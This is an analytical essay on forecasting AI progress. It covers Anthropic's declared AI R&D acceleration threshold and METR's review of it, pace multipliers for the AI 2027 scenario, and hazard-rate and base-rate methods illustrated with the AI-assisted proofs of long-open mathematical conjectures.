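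In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read that version and calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

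METR's broader assessment, published on November 5, drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about 2, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Because the threshold was exactly 2, the measurement could not establish whether it had been reached.

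The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with an earlier model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

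The policy also requires a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which further complicates the baseline. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The company would then be going twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would have gone without AI.

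People with access to the same report drew different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said in its published assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its sale of shares, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

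Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. He also defends the use of expectations, since by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

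A change in pace can take months to show up in scores. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and individual models score up to 4 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the index gains an extra 1.25 points a month, so it takes more than three months to leave the normal range. Training and testing the models adds to the delay. A company that has promised to strengthen its security at the threshold would be several months late if it waited for the scores.

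Outsiders cannot check an expected crossing. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

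Anthropic therefore judges whether its own threshold has been met, and it has an interest in either answer. Meeting the threshold requires expensive security and monitoring work. But rapid progress appeals to investors, and in the same share offering the company presented Claude's help with research as a growing advantage over its competitors.

On November 30, after the declaration, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so delays like these could push the Automated Coder past May 2028 even if Kokotajlo's three inputs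 were correct.

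## Measuring pace against a dated forecast

The AI Futures Project also dates the Automated Coder by comparing events with a scenario it has already published, which avoids having to guess what value an indicator will have at the threshold. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might develop from April 2025 to the end of 2027. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding around the start of 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers for many of the steps, so anyone can check how far along the scenario the world has come.

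### Stretching a scenario

The forecasters write the scenario and later check whether events are roughly following it or have taken a different course. If they are following it, the forecasters estimate a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule.

For example, the scenario has a leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, a little over two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so on this measure progress ran at about 0.4 times the forecast pace.

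To get a new date, the forecasters divide the scenario's remaining time by the multiplier m:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / m

The start is April 2025, or 2025.25. A multiplier of 0.75 moves the forecast date for coding automation from the beginning of 2027 to 2025.25 + 1.75/0.75 = 2027.58, around the end of July 2027.

| Pace multiplier | Coding automation (scenario: start of 2027) | Superintelligence (scenario: end of 2027) |
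|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | End of July 2027 | End of November 2028 |
| 0.84 | End of April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

This method uses the same arithmetic as a progress fraction, with months of the scenario as the unit, though it doesn't require estimating what share of the way to superintelligence AI has come. Coding automation comes 21 months into the scenario. If AI has covered 12 of those months in 16 months of real time, then t = 16 and f = 12/21, and t(1 − f)/f gives 12 more months. Stretching the scenario's remaining 9 months to match the observed pace gives the same answer.

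The advantage of measuring in scenario months is that each month corresponds to events people can look for, and a later month can contain much more progress than an earlier one, so the forecast can include acceleration. Premise 4 then requires a steady multiplier instead of a steady rate. Premise 2 becomes the requirement that the scenario's months are correctly spaced relative to one another. If the scenario allows one year for a step that takes five, no multiplier taken from earlier steps will correct the mistake. The other three premises still apply.

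### The February 2026 scoring

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) put progress at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories gives 58 to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. If those seven all ran at full pace and the other eight, split evenly into four categories, ran at half pace, the average over predictions would be 73%, but the average over the five categories would be 60%. The project prefers to average over categories because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, but the choice matters, because a multiplier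 of 0.84 puts coding automation seven months earlier than 0.65 does.

The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems, the forecasters expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, a gain of less than a fifth of the expected rise. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, including one that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. One exception was the race between companies, in which the forecasters had imagined rivals three to nine months behind the leader but found a gap of two months at most.

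### One indicator, two baselines

The project reported two multipliers for time horizon at an 80% success rate, 0.66 and 1.04, both from the same METR measurements. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph of expected time horizons that the forecasters published in April 2025, but that graph contained an error. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the graph, among runs that reached superhuman coding in March 2027. The stretching formula gives coding automation in November 2027 with the lower multiplier and December 2026 with the higher one.

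Either baseline is defensible. Readers saw the faulty graph, so they could hold the project to that forecast. The corrected curve is a better test of the forecasters' assumptions. But anyone who chooses between them after seeing the data can move the date by almost a year.

The two versions of the project's model also give different baselines for the end of 2026 under the same scenario. A central run of the original model puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks (120 hours). In the newer model, a trajectory built by hand to match the scenario's speed puts it at about one working year (2,000 hours), four doublings longer.

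### A late start or a slow pace

Uplift presents a different difficulty because the forecasters revised its starting value. The scenario has AI speeding up the software side of AI research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. By February, the forecasters had decided that uplift in early 2025 was lower than they had assumed. Their estimates for the end of 2025 were close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario. They scored uplift at 17% of the forecast pace. At that pace, coding automation would arrive in mid-2035.

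A simple example shows why that date is misleading. Suppose forecasters think AI speeds up research by 20% and expect the gain to double to 40% in nine months. The true gain at the start is 10%, and it also doubles, to 20%, in nine months. The gain has grown at the forecast rate but has only reached the scenario's starting point, so the pace multiplier is zero and the stretched date is infinitely far away.

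Shifting the dates is the better correction here. If growth continues as forecast, every later event comes the same nine months late. For AI 2027, that puts coding automation in October 2027.

Forecasters need at least two reliable measurements on the same scale to tell a late start from a slow pace. They had very little such data for uplift. In a METR experiment, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers slower, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median coding uplift of 2x. The two results came from different people doing different work.

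Small delays are ambiguous in the same way. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. Coding automation would move to May 2027 if every five months of the scenario take six, but only to February 2027 if the delay stays at one month.

### What changed by August

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. AI progress had probably sped up, but the forecasters had also changed what they measured. They dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction, which had missed badly. They left out a prediction about the computing budget of China's largest AI company because they had too little data. They also estimated uplift separately for public AI systems and for those that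 companies use internally. Previously, they had used one number to grade both predictions.

Dropping expired predictions is reasonable, since a target that AI missed in 2025 stays missed however fast AI improves afterwards. But dropping them changes the average, raising it if they were slow and lowering it if they were on pace, so scores calculated with and without them are not directly comparable.

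The largest error concerned public attention to AI. The forecasters had chosen an opinion survey to track it, and the survey showed no increase, although they thought AI had become much more prominent. Even if the survey is right, a lack of public attention does not slow AI research, so a forecaster who wants a date for the Automated Coder has good reason to leave this indicator out.

Both scores also average over the whole period since April 2025, so they change slowly when the pace changes. At 0.65, AI would have covered about six months of the scenario by January 2026. At 0.75, the figure Kokotajlo used in August, it would have covered 12 months by then. If the scores were comparable, AI would have covered the second six months in seven months, a pace of almost 0.9.

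Based on this method, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder earlier by only one month. Some of the scenario's other events had not happened. As far as the forecasters knew, China's government had not consolidated the country's AI projects, and they did not think that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached OpenBrain's mid-2026 level of security.

### Why an early multiplier may not last

Even in February, the forecasters did not expect the multiplier to stay at 0.65, because they thought training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly in the following years. With simple stretching, the takeoff (the period from coding automation to superintelligence) ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they added the slower growth to their model, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

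In the original scenario, the takeoff lasts a year. Stretching makes it about 18 months, and the adjustment makes it two years. But slow progress in 2025 is weak evidence of a slow takeoff, because human researchers did most of the work that year, whereas AI does a growing share of it during 2027 in the scenario. In February, Kokotajlo expected coding to be automated in 2029, later than in the adjusted scenario, but he expected the takeoff that followed to last only about a year. Lifland expected a two-year takeoff starting in the early 2030s.

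### How the forecasters' own dates moved

A multiplier below 1 means that events are behind the scenario, but not necessarily behind what Kokotajlo and colleagues expected when they published it. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year at the time and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. AI could therefore progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and still be ahead of his forecast.

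Press coverage blurred this distinction. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that progress was at two-thirds of the expected pace, that AGI would "thus" take longer, and that the authors now expected it between 2029 and 2032. At two-thirds of the scenario's pace, even superintelligence would arrive by mid-2029, so most of that range must have been based on something other than the measured pace.

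The medians moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The last two rows of the table concern a superhuman AI researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 most likely, median somewhat later | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
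| February 2026 | Automated Coder in 2029 | Automated Coder in the early 2030s |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

Part of the change in spring came from faster progress in coding agents. The AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which brings his date forward by five or six months if time horizons double every 3.5 months.

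### How other forecasters did

A survey of 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, analysed by Epoch AI, helps show whether AI 2027's misses were unusual. The AI Digest ran the survey and found respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The last column divides the actual rise by the rise the median respondent expected.

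| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
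| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |

AI progressed at little more than half the expected pace on SWE-bench but much faster than expected on Cybench. The SWE-bench miss in AI 2027 is therefore weak evidence that AI progress as a whole was slow.

The baseline partly explains the twofold error on revenue. The survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the real total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which closes only about a fifth of the gap between forecast and result. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew almost fivefold.

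Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected this to take longer, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of whose long-range forecast to trust.

A wider comparison from October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), looked back over 18 months and found that most forecasts had been too slow. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months, a pace multiplier between a third and 1.

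### Ahead of the scenario in November

Less than three months after the August scoring, the forecasters found that AI was ahead of their scenario on one measure. METR's estimates imply that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI 2027 scenario reaches this speedup five months later. In August, even the most aggressive of their models had given this less than a 4% chance.

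The scenario's uplift of 1.9 for the end of 2026 covers only software research, so it doesn't show that the 1.7 is low. If software normally provides half of all progress and extra computing the other half, a 1.9-fold speed-up in software makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast.

Being five months ahead after 19 months gives a pace multiplier of 24/19, or nearly 1.3. Scaling the scenario's timeline by that factor would put coding automation in August 2026, but it had not happened by October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes humans as still central to the company's research. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. To keep an Automated Coder, they would give up all of their software engineers.

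The acceleration therefore seems to have come before the event that the scenario places before it. No single multiplier can describe this, because speeding up or slowing down a scenario does not change the order of its events.

In November, Lifland and colleagues also used a more flexible method. They kept only the simulated futures from their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures is February 2027, while their simpler extrapolations mostly fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering avoids relying on one scenario, but here it kept only a small, unusual part of a model that had just made a large error. The forecasters describe their search for the cause of that error as highly preliminary.

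They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, a concern that Anthropic's redactions made worse.

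In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. AI could become superhuman at that work and still lack the data to surpass experts in other fields. If someone already expected this bottleneck, faster research at Anthropic is no reason for them to change their mind. Tadepalli also thinks some of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments rather than from AI.

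Ramez Naam thinks, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the forecasters rely on the wrong kind of task. Internal company data show AI succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the time horizons in AI 2027 are more than 100 times longer than these.

The forecasters expected some of that gap, because METR's times are for generally skilled people and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Even a hundredfold gap would take fewer than seven doublings to close, or about two years at one doubling every 3.5 months. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies, so the gap is widening.

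OpenAI's results look better at lower success rates. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so at success rates of about a quarter to a third, the length of tasks they could manage had roughly doubled or more in seven months. A forecaster who compares AI with the scenario at an 80% success rate will therefore get a lower pace multiplier than one who accepts a lower success rate.

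## Milestones that show little progress before they arrive

The AI 2027 forecasters can estimate a pace because their scenario puts many visible events between its start and its end. Other milestones may depend on a single discovery, with no earlier events to count. Mathematical conjectures, precise statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved, are useful examples. A proof is either complete or it isn't, so the end point is exact, but "a third of the way to a proof" may have no meaning.

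### Waiting for one discovery

The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at h per year, the average remaining wait is 1/h years, however long people have already waited. Someone rolling a die for a six needs six rolls on average, and after ten failures still needs an average of six more.

In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson used the example of a project with a 1-in-200 chance of success each year. After a century of failure, the expected wait is still 200 years, and the chance of success within five years is about 2.5%. By contrast, a project made of 200 parts that take a year each would have 100 years left after a century of work, and no chance of finishing in the next five.

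Many goals lie between these cases. Suppose a milestone needs several discoveries, one after another, each with the same constant hazard rate, and the whole sequence takes 200 years on average.

| Discoveries needed | Standard deviation of the total time | Chance of finishing in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 2.5% |
| 2 | 141 years | 0.1% |
| 10 | 63 years | Less than one in a trillion |
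| 100 | 20 years | Practically none |

When a milestone requires a single discovery, progress stays at 0% until the day it reaches 100%, whereas someone who has made five of ten required discoveries can sensibly claim to be halfway.

### Five-twelfths of the zeros

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. He conjectured that all the zeros, except some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

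Mathematicians could not prove this for all the zeros, so they tried to prove it for as many as possible. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) summarizes the progress. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, Selberg showed in 1942 that a positive proportion do, and Conrey showed in 1989 that more than two-fifths do. Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler raised the proven proportion to more than five-twelfths, about 42%, in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ* (2018).

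If 159 years of work had covered five-twelfths of the distance, the progress formula would give another 223 years. At the rate of improvement since 1989, the rest would have taken about a thousand years, but the proof came eight years later.

The hypothesis allows no exceptions, so the 42% did not measure how much of a proof was complete. Because there are infinitely many zeros, even a proportion of 100% would leave room for exceptions. Square numbers, for example, make up only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers, and their share shrinks towards zero as the range grows, even though there are infinitely many of them.

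The record rose sharply in August 2026, when Alpöge and Furman published *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), with an argument found by Anthropic's Claude that raised the proportion to 67.25%. They point out that the argument's ingredients also hold for some related functions for which the equivalent of Riemann's hypothesis is false, so those ingredients alone cannot prove the hypothesis. They also put the limit of this type of argument at about 68%. By October, *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) had reached only 67.35%.

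The old record understated how far known methods could go. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, found that two papers from 2000 already contained the tools to prove that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on the line. Their authors had been at the same institute in the same semester, but nobody combined the tools for 26 years.

### How the proof arrived

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. According to the outline in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof first bounds certain sums over prime numbers. Any zero to the right of the critical line would break that bound, so there are none, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

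The outline does not use the proportion of zeros on the line. The August result may have helped indirectly, since Alpöge worked on both. But Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline starts later, with an argument OpenAI published on October 6.

OpenAI's release that day included a result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which suggests another measure of progress. All the non-trivial zeros lie in a vertical strip, with the critical line down the middle. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had to show that the right half of the strip contains no zeros. Before October, according to a mathematician quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the region known to be free of zeros kept narrowing higher up the strip, so it did not include a band of any fixed width. OpenAI's model proved that such a band exists. Measured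 by the width of this band, progress was 0% for 167 years, rose above zero on October 6, and reached 100% about six weeks later. In 2025, therefore, one reasonable indicator stood at 42% and another at zero.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that independent checking programs accepted all of it. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed checking.

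If the milestone is a proof that people understand, it has not been reached yet. The Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge himself could not yet fully explain the argument. In December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation for human readers, but it does not derive one essential estimate.

### A gap that is almost closed and still open

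The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 17 and 19 do. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million. James Maynard cut the bound to 600, and in 2014 an online collaboration called Polymath cut it to 246.

The fall in the bound on prime gaps from 70 million to 246 covered 99.9997% of the distance to 2. If that took a year, the progress formula gives less than two minutes for the rest. On a logarithmic scale, the fraction is 72%, which implies about five more months. The bound then stayed at 246 for twelve years. Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019) reported that mathematicians knew they needed a wholly new idea.

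They knew this because the method has a limit called the parity barrier. Zhang's successors used sieves, which filter out numbers unlikely to be prime. A sieve of this kind cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number, so it cannot separate primes from products of two primes. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, notes that even assuming a strong unproved conjecture about how primes are distributed, the bound falls only to 6.

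The bound began to move again in August 2026, when Julia Stadlmann proved a bound of 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026). According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), the company Axiom Math used her ideas to reach 212 within three days, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 186. On the logarithmic scale, these results raised the fraction from 72% to 74%. In October, Lewulis still described what a sieve would need to prove a bound of 2 as well beyond reach. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not remove the barrier either, because knowing more about the zeros does not let a sieve detect parity.

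In 2025, the twin prime problem stood at 99.9997% and the other problem at 42%, and mathematicians have proved only the second. The barrier was better evidence than either percentage because it showed that more of the same work would not produce a twin prime proof, although it could not be used to predict when one would come.

### How long conjectures stay open

If forecasters can learn so little from the state of a problem, they can look at how long similar problems lasted. AI Impacts did this for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recording when mathematicians proposed each one and when, if ever, they settled it. An exponential curve with a half-life of about 117 years fitted the data well. That corresponds to an average wait of 169 years, with an open conjecture having a constant 0.6% chance of being settled each year. On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is no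 more likely to be settled in the next year than a new one.

The sample has serious selection problems. Wikipedia's editors are less likely to list a conjecture that someone settled within a year, and some conjectures are famous only because they went unsolved for so long. Both biases make the sample's half-life longer than that of conjectures in general.

The problems behind the smooth curve may also have very different hazard rates. Suppose half of a group of problems each have a 20% chance of being solved in any year, and the other half 1%. In the first year, mathematicians solve 10.5% of them. After ten years, most of the easy ones are gone and mathematicians solve only 3% of the remaining problems a year, although no problem has become harder. Over the centuries that the AI Impacts data covers, the number of mathematicians grew enormously, which should have pushed the rate up. The two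 effects could roughly cancel, so that the rate looks constant.

### Forecasts from elapsed time alone

A forecaster who does not know the hazard rate can estimate it from the record of failure. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n years, the chance of success next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For an event that has never happened, the chance that it happens within the next k years is

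k / (n + 1 + k)

At the end of 2025, the Riemann hypothesis had gone 166 full years without a proof. Laplace's rule gives a 1/168 chance, or about 0.6%, of a proof in 2026, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% only after another 167 years. Each year without a proof makes a low annual chance of success more plausible, so the estimated wait grows.

The answer depends heavily on when the count begins.

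| Count starts from | Full years without a proof by the end of 2025 | Chance in 2026 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann's paper, 1859 | 166 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Hilbert's list of major problems, 1900 | 125 | 0.8% | 7% |
| The $1 million Millennium Prize, 2000 | 25 | 4% | 28% |
| The release of GPT-4, 2023 | 2 | 25% | 77% |

The last row looks best in hindsight, but the rule gives no reason to choose it. Choosing it would also have given every other famous open problem a 25% chance.

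The choice of time unit matters most when the record is short. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a new goal a 50% chance of being reached in its first year if each year counts as one trial. If each month counts as one trial, the chance is 12/13, or 92%.

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist, offered a related argument in *Nature* in 1993. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. There is a 50% chance that this share is between 25% and 75%, in which case the time left is between one-third and three times the time elapsed. In effect, Gott put a random f into the formula t(1 − f)/f. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His method gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

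For the Riemann hypothesis at the end of 2025, Gott's method gives a 50% interval of 55 to 498 more years until a proof, and a chance below 1% of a proof within a year. The method assumes that the question is asked at a random moment, which is doubtful here because people ask more often when a problem will be solved if there has just been a development.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, corrects Laplace's overconfident start. Instead of a 50% chance on the first try, the forecaster chooses a first-trial probability q by looking at comparable goals, such as other ambitious research projects and famous conjectures. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

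1 / (1/q + n)

With q = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. For human-level AI, Davidson counted from 1956 and used a central q of about 1/300 a year. After 64 years without success, that gives a 4% chance of it arriving between 2020 and 2036. Values of q from 1/1,000 to 1/100 give chances of 1.5% to 9%.

Davidson also counted research effort instead of years, which roughly doubled the central estimate to 8% because the number of AI researchers was growing quickly. The difference can be much larger. Suppose yearly effort on a problem doubles every ten years and has done so for a long time. The next ten years will then contain as much effort as all the years before. After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 13% chance of success in the next ten years if we count years, but about 50% if we count small units of effort.

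Counting years can overstate or understate the effort spent on the Riemann hypothesis. Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, described it in May as a problem hardly anyone was trying to solve, so many of the 167 years held little direct work. According to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*, Claude tried more than 600 lines of attack after a single request in late July. If mathematicians had made 1,000 serious attempts before that, a forecast based on the number of attempts would have given those 600 a 37% chance of success. All of them failed. An AI's attempt may count for much less than a mathematician's, and nobody has a good way to convert between the two.

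### Hanson's argument from lumpiness

Hanson accepts that a constant hazard rate would make an early surprise plausible. A 1-in-200 chance that human-level AI arrives next year is, as he says, fairly high for something so important. But he thinks a constant rate is the wrong model because innovation comes mostly in small steps, with few big jumps, and so is not very "lumpy".

1. Progress in AI consists of many small steps.
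2. The whole journey is long, perhaps centuries.
3. Nobody knows exactly how far along we are, but experienced researchers can tell that we are not almost there.
4. Human-level AI is therefore very unlikely within the next few years.

Not knowing how far along we are lowers the chance of imminent arrival less than it seems to. If we are equally likely to be anywhere on a 200-year journey, the chance of being in its last five years is 2.5%, the same as with a constant hazard rate. The chance is lower only if researchers can rule out being in those last years.

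Hanson supports the first premise with evidence from research papers and locomotives. In every field, the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the best available locomotives improved over time without enormous jumps. Big ideas also need many small ones to make them work. This is reasonable evidence about innovation in general, but citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not how far it moved them towards a goal.

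Steady progress in a field can also produce sudden results on a particular problem. AI's mathematical results in 2026 came fairly regularly. AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October and the full Riemann hypothesis in November. Someone who followed only the Riemann hypothesis saw a jump. Hanson could be right that AI improves in small steps and still be surprised by when it passes a particular threshold.

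The second premise depends on whether progress is measured in years or research effort. Hanson contrasts being five years away with being halfway. But if research effort doubles every five years, a milestone five years away is also halfway there in effort, because the next five years will contain as much effort as all of history so far. Hanson gets his estimate of centuries from his own survey of researchers by assuming a steady yearly rate of progress.

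Mathematics provides a test of the third premise, and the experts did badly. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis 35 days before Alpöge announced one. Mowshowitz reports that the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 just before the announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. These forecasts show that people who know a problem deeply can fail to see that its solution is weeks away. One miss does not show that experts always overestimate how long a solution will take, and those who think the twin prime conjecture is far off may be right.

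### What 2026 did to the constant rate

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. By August 2026, mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. The seven problems had been open for a combined total of about 160 years since the prize began, so the hazard rate for each was about 0.6% a year, the same as in the AI Impacts data. Between September and November, AI helped to solve two of the remaining six. If the rate had stayed at 0.6% and the problems were independent, the chance of two or more solutions in three months would have been less than 1 in 25,000.

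OpenAI's October release supports the same conclusion with a larger sample. Its model tried about 4,000 open problems and used an average of three hours of computing per solution found. Mowshowitz reports that the results included 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking. At 0.6% a year, mathematicians would solve about three of those 500 annually, so the release contained about thirty years of progress at the old rate.

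The constant rate failed because it didn't account for changes in the tools used to solve the problems. A new model raises the chance of a solution for thousands of problems at once, so their solution dates are no longer independent. But the higher rate may not last until the next model. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts fell into 372 groups of related results, which leaves most of the 4,000 problems unsolved. Like the harder half of the mixed group above, the remaining problems are on average more difficult for that model, so trying them again with it should produce fewer solutions. The hazard rate probably jumps when a stronger model appears, then falls as that model solves the problems it can.

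This pattern may not apply to every technology. A model can try thousands of proofs in the time engineers take to weld one section of a fusion reactor, and Lean checks whether each proof is correct. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models that solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding, a task with no such checker.

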